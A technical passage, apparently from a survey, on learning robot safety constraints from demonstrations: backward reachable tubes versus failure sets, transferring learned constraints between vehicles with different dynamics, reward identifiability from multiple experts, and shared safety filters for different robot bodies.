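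These cars have no momentum, so their tubes depend on how well each car can counter the disturbance rather than on braking distances. A car's forward speed is a nominal 0.6 plus the speed control, so the agile car can reverse at 0.9 and the sluggish car at only 0.1. The disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. If the agile car faces the obstacle and the disturbance pushes it straight ahead, it can back away faster than it drifts. The sluggish car cannot, so it has to turn away in time, and it also turns more slowly.

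The sluggish car had the larger true tube, and in plots, the constraint learned from each car resembled that car's tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the experts' coverage. They stopped at about 200 tasks because the algorithm has to train a new policy for every task in every round.

They also measured accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall), averaged over three random seeds, but give the values only in a bar chart. In the caption they describe these as scores against the true failure set, but in the text they use them as evidence that the algorithm recovers the tube. The difference between the two sets matters little for the agile car, because its tube is barely larger than the obstacle. For the sluggish car, a perfect match with the failure set would count against the theorem. The plots of the sluggish car's constraint are therefore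 better evidence than the scores, but they cover only one obstacle and one kind of vehicle.

The agile car helps explain how earlier researchers could have missed the problem. If a robot can stop or turn almost instantly, it can avoid failure from nearly every state where it has not already failed, so its tube and failure set nearly coincide. A learner that recovers the tube then appears to have recovered the norm. Qadri and colleagues point out that agile systems are common in research on constraint inference. Kim and colleagues' simulated ant, for example, learned a constraint that roughly matched the walls of its maze. Either theory would predict this match if the ant could stop within a short distance of a wall.

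Recovering the tube is an advantage on the machine used for the demonstrations. A controller given the tube does not have to learn which states lead to a crash, so it should need fewer samples to learn a safe policy. Engineers could also use constraint inference to estimate a tube when nobody has specified the failure set.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) is an example of this second use. A control barrier function marks out a region that a machine can always stay inside. Engineers can use one to build a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces those it judges unsafe. Roboticists have built related filters for robot arms from learned tubes. Training a barrier function usually requires examples of safe and unsafe states. These are hard to label when a machine's controls are so limited that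 failure can become unavoidable before it happens, or when the expert is avoiding something that nobody has identified. The method instead uses a model of the dynamics, a reference controller that ignores safety, and demonstrations by an expert who follows that controller as far as safety allows.

### Using one vehicle's boundary on another

Suppose an engineer installs the truck's learned boundary in the car. At 20 m/s, the car must then stay at least 50 m from the wall, although it could stop from 25 m. It has to brake gently from 50 m instead of hard from 25 m, so it reaches the wall 1.25 seconds later than necessary. In heavy traffic, where clear stretches of 50 m are rare, the boundary might prevent the car from driving at 20 m/s at all.

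The car's boundary is more dangerous in the truck. Suppose a safety filter checks only whether the current state is inside the boundary. When the truck is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the filter lets it continue because 30 m is more than the car's 25 m. But the truck can no longer stop in time. Even if it brakes fully at that point, it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 30), or about 12.6 m/s. If it brakes only when the filter intervenes at 25 m, it hits the wall at about 14.1 m/s.

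A planner that looks ahead using the truck's dynamics would avoid this crash, even with the car's boundary. It would predict that a truck at 30 m will cross the boundary however hard it brakes, so it would start braking earlier. The car's boundary shrinks to the wall as the speed falls to zero, so the truck must be able to stop before the wall. From 20 m/s that takes 50 m, the same distance that a tube learned for the truck would require.

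| Boundary learned from | Used in | Filter that checks only the current state, at 20 m/s | Planner that uses the new vehicle's dynamics, at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Car | Forbids 25–50 m, where the car could still stop | Forbids the same distances |
| Car | Truck | Permits 25–50 m, where the truck can no longer stop | Keeps the truck at least 50 m away |

Looking ahead thus prevents the missed violation, because the planner can calculate which states lead into the forbidden region and add them when that region is too small for the new vehicle. The over-restriction remains when the region is too large, because the planner has no information about why the states were forbidden and therefore no basis for removing any.

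Qadri and colleagues analyse transfer on the assumption that the new system plans in this way. They compare three systems that differ only in their control limits. The most agile system can avoid failure from any state outside F, so its tube equals F. The moderately agile system has a larger tube that contains F, and the least agile system's tube contains the other two. They base their conclusions on this nesting and do not train any policies under a transferred constraint.

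If the constraint comes from the most agile system, the learner recovers F, and either of the other systems can use it without loss. A constraint from a less agile system is too large for a more agile one, as when the car uses the truck's boundary. Both conclusions follow from the proof about the two drivers.

In their remaining case, a constraint passes from the moderately agile system to the least agile one. They conclude that this too makes the new system overcautious, but that does not follow from their assumptions. The moderately agile system's tube contains F and lies inside the least agile system's tube, and every constraint in that range makes the least agile system behave the same way. For example, when the truck uses the car's boundary, its planner keeps it 50 m from the wall and no further.

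The constraint could be too restrictive in that direction if the tubes are not nested. For instance, one vehicle might brake better while the other turns better, so each could escape from states that the other cannot. A planner for one vehicle that used the other's boundary would then avoid some of those states unnecessarily.

This analysis helps reconcile Qadri and colleagues' theorem with the successful transfers from the Ant to other simulated robots. Each new agent in those tests trained in its own body, so it could learn to turn back soon enough, as a planner would. The tests could therefore reveal an overly restrictive constraint, but they were unlikely to reveal the crashes that happen when a filter checks only the current state.

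### Choosing features that do not depend on dynamics

Qadri and colleagues compare the failure set to a reward function and the tube to a value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state onwards. A value function makes it easy to choose good actions, but it depends on the dynamics and is therefore harder to transfer, so researchers often prefer to learn rewards. They point out, however, that the usual arguments for transferring rewards assume the learner uses features that do not depend on the dynamics, whereas their own experiments used the raw state. They suggest that constraints might also transfer better with such features, provided the new system could match the expert's behaviour as measured by those features.

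In the wall example, an engineer could give the learner the vehicle's position but not its speed. If the truck sometimes creeps up to the wall to park, the demonstrations contain every position in front of the wall, and the learner can forbid only the wall itself. The learned constraint leaves out the truck's braking distance because the learner has no way to represent it. This may partly explain why the boundary learned from the Ant's x and y coordinates suited the Point.

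The approach can also produce a worse proxy than the tube. If every demonstration shows the truck on a motorway at 20 m/s, the truck never comes within 50 m of the wall, and a learner that sees only positions will infer "stay 50 m from the wall". That rule forbids the truck from getting closer even at low speed.

Choosing the features also requires some knowledge of the norm. Position is enough to learn "do not hit the wall", but "do not touch the loading dock at more than 0.5 m/s" is impossible to learn unless the engineer also includes speed.

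### Using optimality to locate the constraint

Another reply is that the learner should account for the dynamics explicitly, so that it can explain early braking without forbidding anything 50 m from the wall. Zhang and colleagues do this with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimal solution to a constrained problem normally has to meet. Their version adds up the reward, the dynamics and the constraint over the demonstrated trajectory:

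L = −Σ r(x_t, u_t) + Σ ν_t · (x_{t+1} − f(x_t, u_t)) + Σ λ_t c(x_t, u_t)

Here x_t and u_t are the state and action at step t, f predicts the next state, and the constraint is c ≤ 0. The multipliers ν_t and λ_t measure how much the expert's reward would change if the dynamics and the constraint, respectively, were relaxed slightly at step t. At an optimum, small changes to the states and actions leave L unchanged. The multiplier λ_t is never negative, and it can be positive only when the expert is exactly at the limit (c = 0).

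Suppose the truck drives at full speed, then brakes as hard as it can and stops with its bumper at the wall. The wall constrains the truck directly only at the end. The multipliers ν_t carry that effect back through the earlier steps, so the learner can account for the braking without a constraint at 50 m.

This shows that the wall is enough to explain the driving, but not that it is the only explanation. By Qadri and colleagues' argument, the same driving is also optimal for someone who avoids the tube, so in general the conditions should fit the tube too. The learner needs more information to choose between them.

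In one version of Zhang and colleagues' method, the designer supplies that information by specifying the form of the constraint and leaving one number unknown. For the Half-Cheetah, the designer specified a minimum x-position, and the method had to estimate its value, which was −3. It learned the dynamics from one expert trajectory and estimated the minimum at −2.98. For a quadcopter avoiding a sphere with a known centre, it recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly, and for a simulated swimming robot it estimated 0.048 when the true value was 0.04. For the Ant, it estimated the boundary at −2.05 instead of −3, which over-restricts the robot by almost one unit. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

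ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from suboptimal trajectories, was given the same form of constraint. It set the Half-Cheetah's boundary at −1.23, which is much too strict, and the Ant's at −3.99, which is too lax.

These estimates suggest that optimality conditions can find a constraint accurately when the designer knows its form. They do not contradict Qadri and colleagues' theorem, because the designer chose a fixed limit on position as the form, and such a limit cannot represent a tube that grows with speed.

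### Counterfactual trajectories

Zhang and colleagues' other version, CF-KKT, represents the constraint with a neural network, so the constraint's form does not have to be specified in advance. It simulates alternatives to the expert's behavior by starting from a demonstrated state, randomly perturbing the expert's actions for 24 steps, and predicting the outcome with its learned dynamics model. If an alternative would have produced a higher reward than the expert's actions, CF-KKT treats it as evidence of a forbidden region.

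The comparison includes an estimate of the reward after the last step. In the ideal version, this estimate equals the best reward the expert could obtain from there without breaking the constraint, or minus infinity if no safe continuation exists. Zhang and colleagues prove that under these conditions, an alternative that scores higher than the expert must break the constraint at some step.

The infinite penalty matters to the dispute about the tube. Suppose an alternative takes the truck to 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the simulation stops there. The truck has not hit anything, but it has no safe continuation, so the alternative scores minus infinity and the learner discards it. Every remaining alternative contains an actual violation, not merely a state that makes one inevitable.

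The working method is less precise because it learns to estimate future reward from the expert's trajectories. None of these includes a doomed state, so training doesn't teach the method to assign such states a value of minus infinity. Even so, across five simulated robot tasks, between 92% and 100% of the selected alternatives contained a real violation.

A bigger problem is that the proof does not identify which step broke the constraint. CF-KKT raises the average cost over the whole alternative, including the steps before the violation. For the Half-Cheetah, none of the selected alternatives violated the constraint at the first step, but 83% did at the last. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot that had to keep the angle of its foot within limits, the share in violation rose from 8% to 72%. Some of the earlier states that CF-KKT pushes towards "forbidden" are therefore on the way to a violation,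 as the states in a tube are. Others may be harmless, if the robot could still have avoided the violation from there.

The optimality conditions counteract this by penalising any cost function that forbids what the expert did. Zhang and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and measured the share of test transitions that the learned constraint permitted. The constraint learned with the counterfactuals alone permitted none. The one learned with the optimality conditions alone permitted more than the true constraint did on four of the five tasks. When both were used, the share differed from the true constraint's by an average of 12 percentage points.

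Zhang and colleagues also tested CF-KKT in four small mazes, where the robot was a point with momentum, so it needed distance to brake. They scored the overlap between the learned forbidden region and the true one as the area both covered divided by the area either covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. But they took these measurements with the point's speed set to zero. A stationary point outside an obstacle can stay where it is, so at zero speed the tube and the failure set are the same.

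A measurement at full speed could have distinguished them. The maze is 2 units wide. According to the equations of motion, the point reaches about 0.67 units per second along an axis and then needs almost 0.1 units to stop. The measurement grid was fine enough to show a margin of that size.

On the five robot tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints committed between 35% and 97% fewer violations than those trained with constraints from ICSDICE. In all of these tests, though, the robot that used the constraint had the same dynamics as the one that gave the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also analyze errors in the learned dynamics mathematically, but only for a learner that slightly misjudges the expert's own dynamics, not for a different robot that uses the learned constraint. Their work therefore doesn't show whether CF-KKT's constraints would suit a robot with weaker brakes,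 for example.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay's earlier method is more conservative about which states it labels forbidden. It also uses trajectories that would have beaten the expert's, with dynamics given in advance, and infers that each must contain a forbidden state. But it guarantees that a state is forbidden only if every set of forbidden states consistent with the data includes it. The true failure set is one of those sets, so the method cannot guarantee that a state is forbidden if it lies in the tube but outside the failure set.

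However, the method may guarantee very little. If the truck takes a shortcut through the wall at speed, it first passes through the tube, and the learner often cannot identify which state along that path was forbidden. It can rule out a state as forbidden only if an expert has passed through it safely, and the truck never passes safely through its own tube. Because the car passes safely through part of the truck's tube, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid.

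## The case that varied dynamics can reveal the norm

If one vehicle's demonstrations cannot separate the norm from the vehicle's own limits, observing the same expert under different dynamics may help, since the limits should change while the norm stays the same. Researchers have developed this idea most fully for inverse reinforcement learning, where the expert's unknown reward corresponds to the norm. Their theorems show how varied dynamics can help identify rewards, but they rely on assumptions that hard constraints do not always meet.

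### Potential shaping

Suppose a robot works in a corridor beside a room it should stay out of. At each step it can stay where it is or go through the door. The true reward is −1 for each step that starts in the room and 0 for each that starts in the corridor, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An expert that starts in the corridor will stay there.

Now give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and define a new reward:

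r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The robot gains the potential of each state it enters and gives up the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole run these gains and losses cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the best policy stays the best. This kind of change to a reward is called potential shaping. With a potential of 0 for the corridor and 10 for the room, the rewards become:

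| Robot's position | Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | Enter the room | 0 | 9 |
| Room | Stay | −1 | −2 |
| Room | Leave | −1 | −11 |

Entering the room and leaving at once totals −0.9 under both rewards, since 9 − 0.9 × 11 is also −0.9. Staying in the corridor totals 0 under both, so watching the expert would never show which reward it had.

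Then the door starts to stick, and half of all attempts to enter fail. The shaped reward still gives 9 for every attempt, but the robot gets the −11 only when it gets in. An attempt, followed by an exit if it succeeds, is now worth 9 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 11, or 4.05 on average. A robot trained on this reward would keep trying to enter the room that the expert avoided, because the bonus of 9 was a proxy that depended on the door always opening.

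A reward that also depended on the next state would avoid this problem, because the robot would receive the bonus only when the door opened. But such rewards introduce another ambiguity, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses. When an action has several possible outcomes, the expert's choice depends only on their average reward, so a learner can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same.

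In their example, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each outcome. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left, they produce identical behavior on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every move is straight, the first reward sends the agent right and the second sends it left.

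Skalse and Abate prove that, for any state and action where the source and target transitions differ, a reward can fit the source perfectly and still take any value in the target. This holds however small the difference between the settings is. They prove a similar result for a target with a different discount factor.

The theorem describes which rewards are consistent with the demonstrations, and a particular algorithm might still choose a sensible one. A small change in the dynamics can do much harm only if the rewards are extreme. For example, if the probability of one of two outcomes rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the average reward can shift by 1 only if the two outcomes differ in reward by 100. A designer can rule out such a large difference by limiting the size of the rewards.

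### Two experts and the rank condition

In the corridor example, a second set of demonstrations with the sticking door would settle the matter by ruling out the shaped reward. An expert with that reward would keep trying to get in, but the real expert stays in the corridor.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that two experts with the same reward but different dynamics can in general be enough to identify that reward, under a condition that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. Both groups assume that the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness equal to λ times the entropy of its choices. Such an expert gives every action some probability, and those probabilities show how much worse one action is than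 another.

For an expert with policy π, pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes π optimal and gives it v as its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

One expert therefore leaves one free number per state. A second expert gives a second formula of this kind, with its own policy, dynamics and value function. Since both experts have the same reward, the two formulas must agree for every state and action. That gives a set of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding the same constant to every reward changes nobody's behavior. The experts therefore identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

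rank [ I − γ₁P₁(a)   I − γ₂P₂(a) ] = 2|S| − 1

where I is the identity matrix, P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities for action a, and the full matrix stacks one such row of blocks for each action.

Each set of dynamics has its own family of undetectable shaping changes to the reward. The rank condition holds when the only changes in both families are constants. For the two doors, the matrix has the required rank of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

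The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all of them met it. On a grid of 100 squares, making 20% of one expert's moves and 40% of the other's random was enough to meet it.

However, it always fails if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days would not affect any choice, so observing more experts could not reveal it. This gap is harmless until a new body can control the variable, as when a robot that has always worked under lights controlled by someone else gains a way to switch them off.

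An engineer with one particular target also doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned from two experts is good enough for a third setting if and only if an expert in that setting would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a windy grid where the wind was part of the state. Four experts with different winds were enough to train an optimal policy for other wind patterns, even though the reward remained unidentifiable.

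### When the experts differ too little

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. In practice the learner has a finite number of demonstrations, so it can only find a reward under which the experts look nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that relying on such a reward can go badly wrong.

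The counterexample has two states, two actions and a true reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under the first dynamics, the agent lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. Under the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. Suppose the learner recovers the true reward with its sign reversed. The expert under the first dynamics cannot influence which state it reaches, so it acts at random under either reward. The expert under the second has almost no influence, so it acts almost at random too. Both experts therefore look optimal or nearly optimal under the reversed reward.

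In a third setting, where actions matter a great deal, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81. For scale, a reward of 1 at every step totals 10 at the discount factor used, 0.9.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the two sets of dynamics are. They treat each reward function as a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. The reward changes that can't be detected under one set of dynamics form a flat subspace, like a line or a plane. Each expert narrows the true reward to a shifted copy of its own subspace, and the learner looks for where the two copies meet. A slight error in either copy moves the meeting point only a little if they cross at a wide angle, but a long way if they are almost parallel.

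Principal angles extend this idea to more dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

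If the learned reward makes each expert's behavior optimal to within ε̂, then a policy trained on that reward under any other dynamics loses at most

ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂ / 2)]

where η and σ depend on the entropy bonus and the size of the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The bound is too loose to certify a real robot. With the usual entropy bonus, it includes the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H is 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the weight on entropy. For two actions, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and τ = 1, the product of these two factors alone is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the result covers the worst case and that the constants might be improved.

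Results from a gridworld experiment agreed with the qualitative prediction. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The learned reward was then tested in a south wind and on a windless grid where each command moved the agent in a different direction than it had for the experts. Stronger winds during the demonstrations made θ₂ larger, and the reward transferred better to both test settings.

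Their other theorem covers a single expert. In a target with dynamics P, the loss is at most

ε = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) }

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and the target, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner considers. Here a small angle is an advantage. An engineer with two experts wants their dynamics to differ widely, while an engineer with only one wants the target to be close to the source.

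This theorem is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that no target is close enough, because the two results make different assumptions about rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use rewards that depend only on the state and action, and the finite D rules out extreme values. Skalse and Abate's result needs rewards that depend on the next state, and it sets no limit on their size.

Yue and colleagues adapt the single-expert theorem to costs, which gives the bound on lost reward mentioned earlier:

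ε = (2/η) · max{ d² sin²(θ_max) / 2, 2ε₁/σ }

Here d is the distance between the true and learned costs, ignoring differences that are undetectable under the target's dynamics. The term ε₁ is the loss that the learned cost would cause under the source dynamics with the target's rewards and penalty weight. A better estimate of the cost or a target closer to the source lowers the bound. The paper leaves demonstrations from several experts to future work, so its theory has no equivalent of the two-expert theorem, the result that would let an engineer use varied dynamics to find a constraint.

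### Choosing which dynamics to demonstrate in

Expert demonstrations are expensive, but changing the setting can be cheap. A robotics lab can easily alter the weight or friction of the objects its robot handles. Villin and colleagues asked which settings a learner should choose if it wants a transferable reward from as few demonstrations as possible. Their method has a finite list of available dynamics and works as follows:

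1. Cycle through the list, collecting demonstrations under each set of dynamics in turn, until the reward estimate is reasonably accurate.
2. For each set of dynamics on the list, estimate how much a further demonstration there would add to what the learner already has.
3. Ask the expert to demonstrate under the dynamics with the largest gain.
4. Update the reward estimate and return to step 2.

The gain in step 2 depends on how strongly the expert's behavior responds to small changes in the reward. An expert whose actions have no effect, like the first one in the counterexample, would behave the same way under any reward, so the learner gains nothing by watching it. The gain is large when the expert's behavior responds to parts of the reward that the learner has little evidence about.

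After the initial cycling, the bound on the worst loss across the listed dynamics falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the cycling stage. If the learner kept cycling, the bound would grow with the length of the list, because the learner would keep returning to dynamics from which it could learn nothing more.

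In a test with 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling reached with 100, which is where the headline figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from. However, this version of active choice skipped the initial cycling that the guarantee depends on. The version that kept the initial cycling caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The method often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no square it can reach is better than another. An environment may therefore be useful for learning a norm even if it is a poor place to perform the task.

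Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 sets of dynamics not on the list. The table gives the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly varied" lists, any two sets of dynamics differed by a similar amount. The "unevenly varied" lists mixed near-duplicates with outliers.

| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without initial cycling | 2.86 | 12.63 |
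| Initial cycling, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Expert's actions copied under one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the dynamics varied evenly, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one setting, and how the learner chose among them hardly mattered. The choice mattered more when the list of settings was uneven. The last two rows count against the idea that a reward naturally transfers better than a policy, because a reward inferred in a single setting transferred worse than copying what the expert did.

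For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term that can be reduced only by changing the list, not by adding demonstrations. This term covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new setting but do not affect behavior in any of the listed ones. For example, if no robot on the list could reach a high shelf, the demonstrations would not show what a taller robot should avoid there.

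These results apply to problems small enough to list every state, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Villin and colleagues also assume that the expert follows the entropy model with a known degree of randomness, but they show that departures from this model add an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

### Where hard constraints differ

All of these methods need the experts to share a reward, but a constraint can prevent this even when the experts share both a goal and a norm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert with known safety costs c and an unknown reward r. They show that, under mild conditions, an expert that maximises r while keeping its expected cost within a limit behaves exactly like an unconstrained expert with the reward r − λc. The weight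 λ has to be just large enough to keep the expert within the limit, so it depends on the dynamics.

Suppose two robot arms are each allowed to break a glass in at most one run in a hundred. A steady arm might stay within that limit with a light penalty, while a shaky one needs a heavy penalty. The two arms then act on different combined rewards, although they share the same goal and the same limit on breakages, so a learner could not find one reward that explains both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the combined reward need not carry over to new dynamics or constraints.

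This difficulty looks manageable when the learner already knows r. The learner could then fit one cost function with a separate weight for each arm, much as Kim and colleagues' method does for each task.

State-only rewards expose a more serious one. These are rewards that depend on where the agent is but not on what it does there, and a single expert can sometimes identify them. The shaped reward in the corridor example gives 0 for staying in the corridor and 9 for leaving it, so a learner that considers only state-only rewards would reject it at once. In general, shaping can hide in a state-only reward only if every action leads to the same average potential. Rolland and colleagues cite the condition that excludes this, apart from constants:

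rank [ P(a₁) − P(a₂) ; … ; P(a₁) − P(a_k) ] = |S| − 1

where k is the number of actions and the semicolons separate stacked blocks. Roughly, different actions must lead to sufficiently different places.

A state-only constraint, however, may not be identifiable from one expert. The learner in Qadri and colleagues' theorem was restricted to functions of the state, yet it still recovered the backward reachable tube, which depends on the dynamics. The restriction does not exclude the tube because the tube is itself a function of the state, which can include speed as well as position.

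The theorems about rewards can distinguish a penalty at the wall from a penalty throughout the tube because they assume the expert sometimes enters the tube. Suppose a truck that enters the tube spends two steps there and then hits the wall, while a safe alternative route is worth 0. Ignoring discounting and the bonus for randomness during those steps, entering the tube is worth −1 if only the wall carries a penalty of 1, and −3 if each of the two earlier steps carries the same penalty. An expert with an entropy weight of 1 chooses an option in proportion to the exponential of its value, so it would enter the tube about 27% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. A few hundred demonstrations would easily distinguish the two cases.

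With a penalty of 100, the values are −100 and −300. The expert would enter the tube with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ in the first case and far less in the second, so nobody could collect enough demonstrations to see the difference. A hard constraint is equivalent to an infinite penalty, which makes both probabilities exactly zero. No number of demonstrations would then provide the evidence needed to identify a state-only reward.

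Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 analysis supports the same conclusion. They show that identifying a reward up to potential shaping depends on the entropy bonus and can fail when the expert faces a safety constraint. Their later bound for two experts also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The methods therefore work best for norms that experts occasionally break, such as keeping a comfortable distance from other people, and worst for norms that experts never break, which include most of the norms that matter for safety.

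### Combining constraints from several bodies

Varied dynamics can still help with hard constraints, because if one body passes through a state safely, that state is allowed for all of them. Qadri and colleagues use this fact when they propose forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids.

Suppose each learner recovers its body's tube perfectly. The failure set F lies inside every tube, so it lies inside their intersection, and the combined constraint never permits an actual violation. But the intersection may be larger than F. If it is, more demonstrations from the same bodies cannot shrink it, because by the earlier argument about the two drivers, each body would behave exactly the same way if the intersection were the true norm.

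Several bodies can therefore reveal the failure set only if their tubes have nothing in common beyond that set. This requirement is roughly the counterpart, for hard constraints, of the rank condition for rewards, but it is harder to meet. Two small, random differences in dynamics usually satisfy the rank condition, whereas two slightly different trucks have tubes that overlap almost completely.

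When the tubes are nested, their intersection is the smallest tube, which belongs to the most agile body. If a car and a truck differ only in their brakes, the truck's demonstrations clear no state that the car's have not already cleared, and adding ten more trucks would not change that. The car alone would give the same result, which would match the norm only as closely as the car's tube does.

The proposal is more useful when the bodies are agile in different ways. For example, a top-heavy van might brake at 8 m/s² but tip over if it swerves, while a light cart might have very weak brakes but be able to steer around an obstacle in one second at any speed. The van's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, while the distance the cart travels as it swerves grows in proportion to its speed.

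| Speed | Van needs | Cart needs | Forbidden by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 10 m | Less than 6.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 20 m | Less than 20 m |

Neither tube contains the other, so the intersection is smaller than both. It is still far from the norm, "do not hit the obstacle", because at 20 m/s it forbids everything within 20 m. A third vehicle that could both brake and swerve well might remove much of that space from the intersection. The best set of bodies is therefore one in which each can escape situations that the others cannot. Adding more bodies, or different ones, may achieve little if they lack this property.

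The combined constraint also cannot replace each vehicle's own margin. At 20 m/s and 22 m from the obstacle, the van is outside the forbidden region but can no longer stop in time, so it still needs a planner that looks ahead or a new tube computed from the combined region.

Taking the intersection of imperfect learned constraints reduces over-restriction, because one expert may have safely crossed a state that another happened never to visit. But it also makes missed violations more likely, because the combined constraint permits any state that even one learner wrongly permits. If each of five learners had an independent 5% chance of missing a particular piece of wall, the combined constraint would miss it about 23% of the time.

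A more cautious rule would permit a state only if some expert had passed through it or very close to it, and would disregard states that a learned constraint permits only by extrapolation. This would prevent one badly trained network from making the rule permit unsafe states, but it would also forbid much safe space that no expert had visited.

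## One safety model for many robots, or a separate one for each

Two papers from August and September 2026 disagree about whether robots with different bodies can get their safety margins from one shared model.

Tabbara and colleagues train one safety filter on several robots and give it a description of whichever body it is controlling. They expect this to work because detecting an obstacle and recognising that it should be avoided are much the same on every robot, even though the avoiding movement differs. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, by engineers at the company Guangdong Bifang, also favours sharing perception and short-term prediction, since a door swings the same way whichever robot opens it. But the engineers keep each robot's physical limits in a separate module. They argue that a network trained on pooled data would "interpolate between platforms exactly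 where interpolation is dangerous". For example, a network trained on a car that stops in 25 m and a truck that stops in 50 m might predict a stopping distance in between for a new van, regardless of its brakes.

Both groups write the norm by hand, mostly as a ban on collisions, rather than inferring it from demonstrations. Their work is therefore evidence about whether a machine can find the right boundary for a new body once it is given the norm.

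### Policies that ignore the body

Roboticists often leave the robot's body out of a policy and specify only the path of the hand, so that the policy can learn from many different arms or from a person carrying a gripper with no arm attached. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSteer*, used demonstrations from a floating gripper to train such policies for three tasks, then ran them on nine simulated arms. Without obstacles, the arms completed 90.0% of the tasks. With obstacles, they completed 35.7%, and 57.6% of runs included a collision.

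EmbodiSteer accounts for the robot's body while the policy is running. The policy generates each motion by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. After each step, EmbodiSteer uses the arm's kinematic model to work out the joint movements and measures the clearance around the whole arm. If the clearance is too small, it moves the joints away from the obstacle while disturbing the hand as little as possible. The collision rate fell to 11.5% and the success rate rose to 64.2%. Correcting the motion only once, after the policy had finished its plan, left the collision rate at 17.9%.

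The method also worked on two real arms, where collisions fell from 58 of 60 runs to 4 and successes rose from 25 to 47. It does not guarantee safety, though. It uses a linear approximation of the constraint and reacts only once the arm is close to an obstacle.

Mobile robots have the same problem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EA-Nav*, point out that a cat can fit through a narrow gap that a car has to drive around, so a camera image alone does not determine a safe path. They give their navigation network the robot's length, width and height, and the height of the tallest obstacle it can cross. These inputs don't include the robot's braking ability, so a network can account for a robot's body and still lack the information it needs to predict stopping distance.

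### How CrossSafe describes a robot

CrossSafe, Tabbara and colleagues' filter, represents a robot as a list with one entry for each moving link. At every control step it does the following:

1. A pretrained network called HoloBrain-0 processes the camera images and joint readings. It produces a set of scene patches, each with a position in 3D, and an entry for each link.
2. CrossSafe adds 16 numbers to each entry. They include the link's position as a fraction of the arm's reach, its orientation, its velocity and its place in the chain from base to hand.
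3. An attention mechanism adds information about the surroundings to each entry. Its weights depend on what each scene patch contains and on its distance and direction from the link.
4. A network called the critic scores the planner's proposed action for each link and combines the scores into one value, which is close to the lowest of them.
5. If the value is zero or more, the robot carries out the action. If it is negative, a second network replaces the action with joint movements of its own, and the planner makes a new plan from wherever the robot ends up.

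CrossSafe describes links by their positions because joint angles mean different things on different robots, as manufacturers choose different zero points and directions of rotation. The list of links can be any length, so the same network can control arms with six joints or seven.

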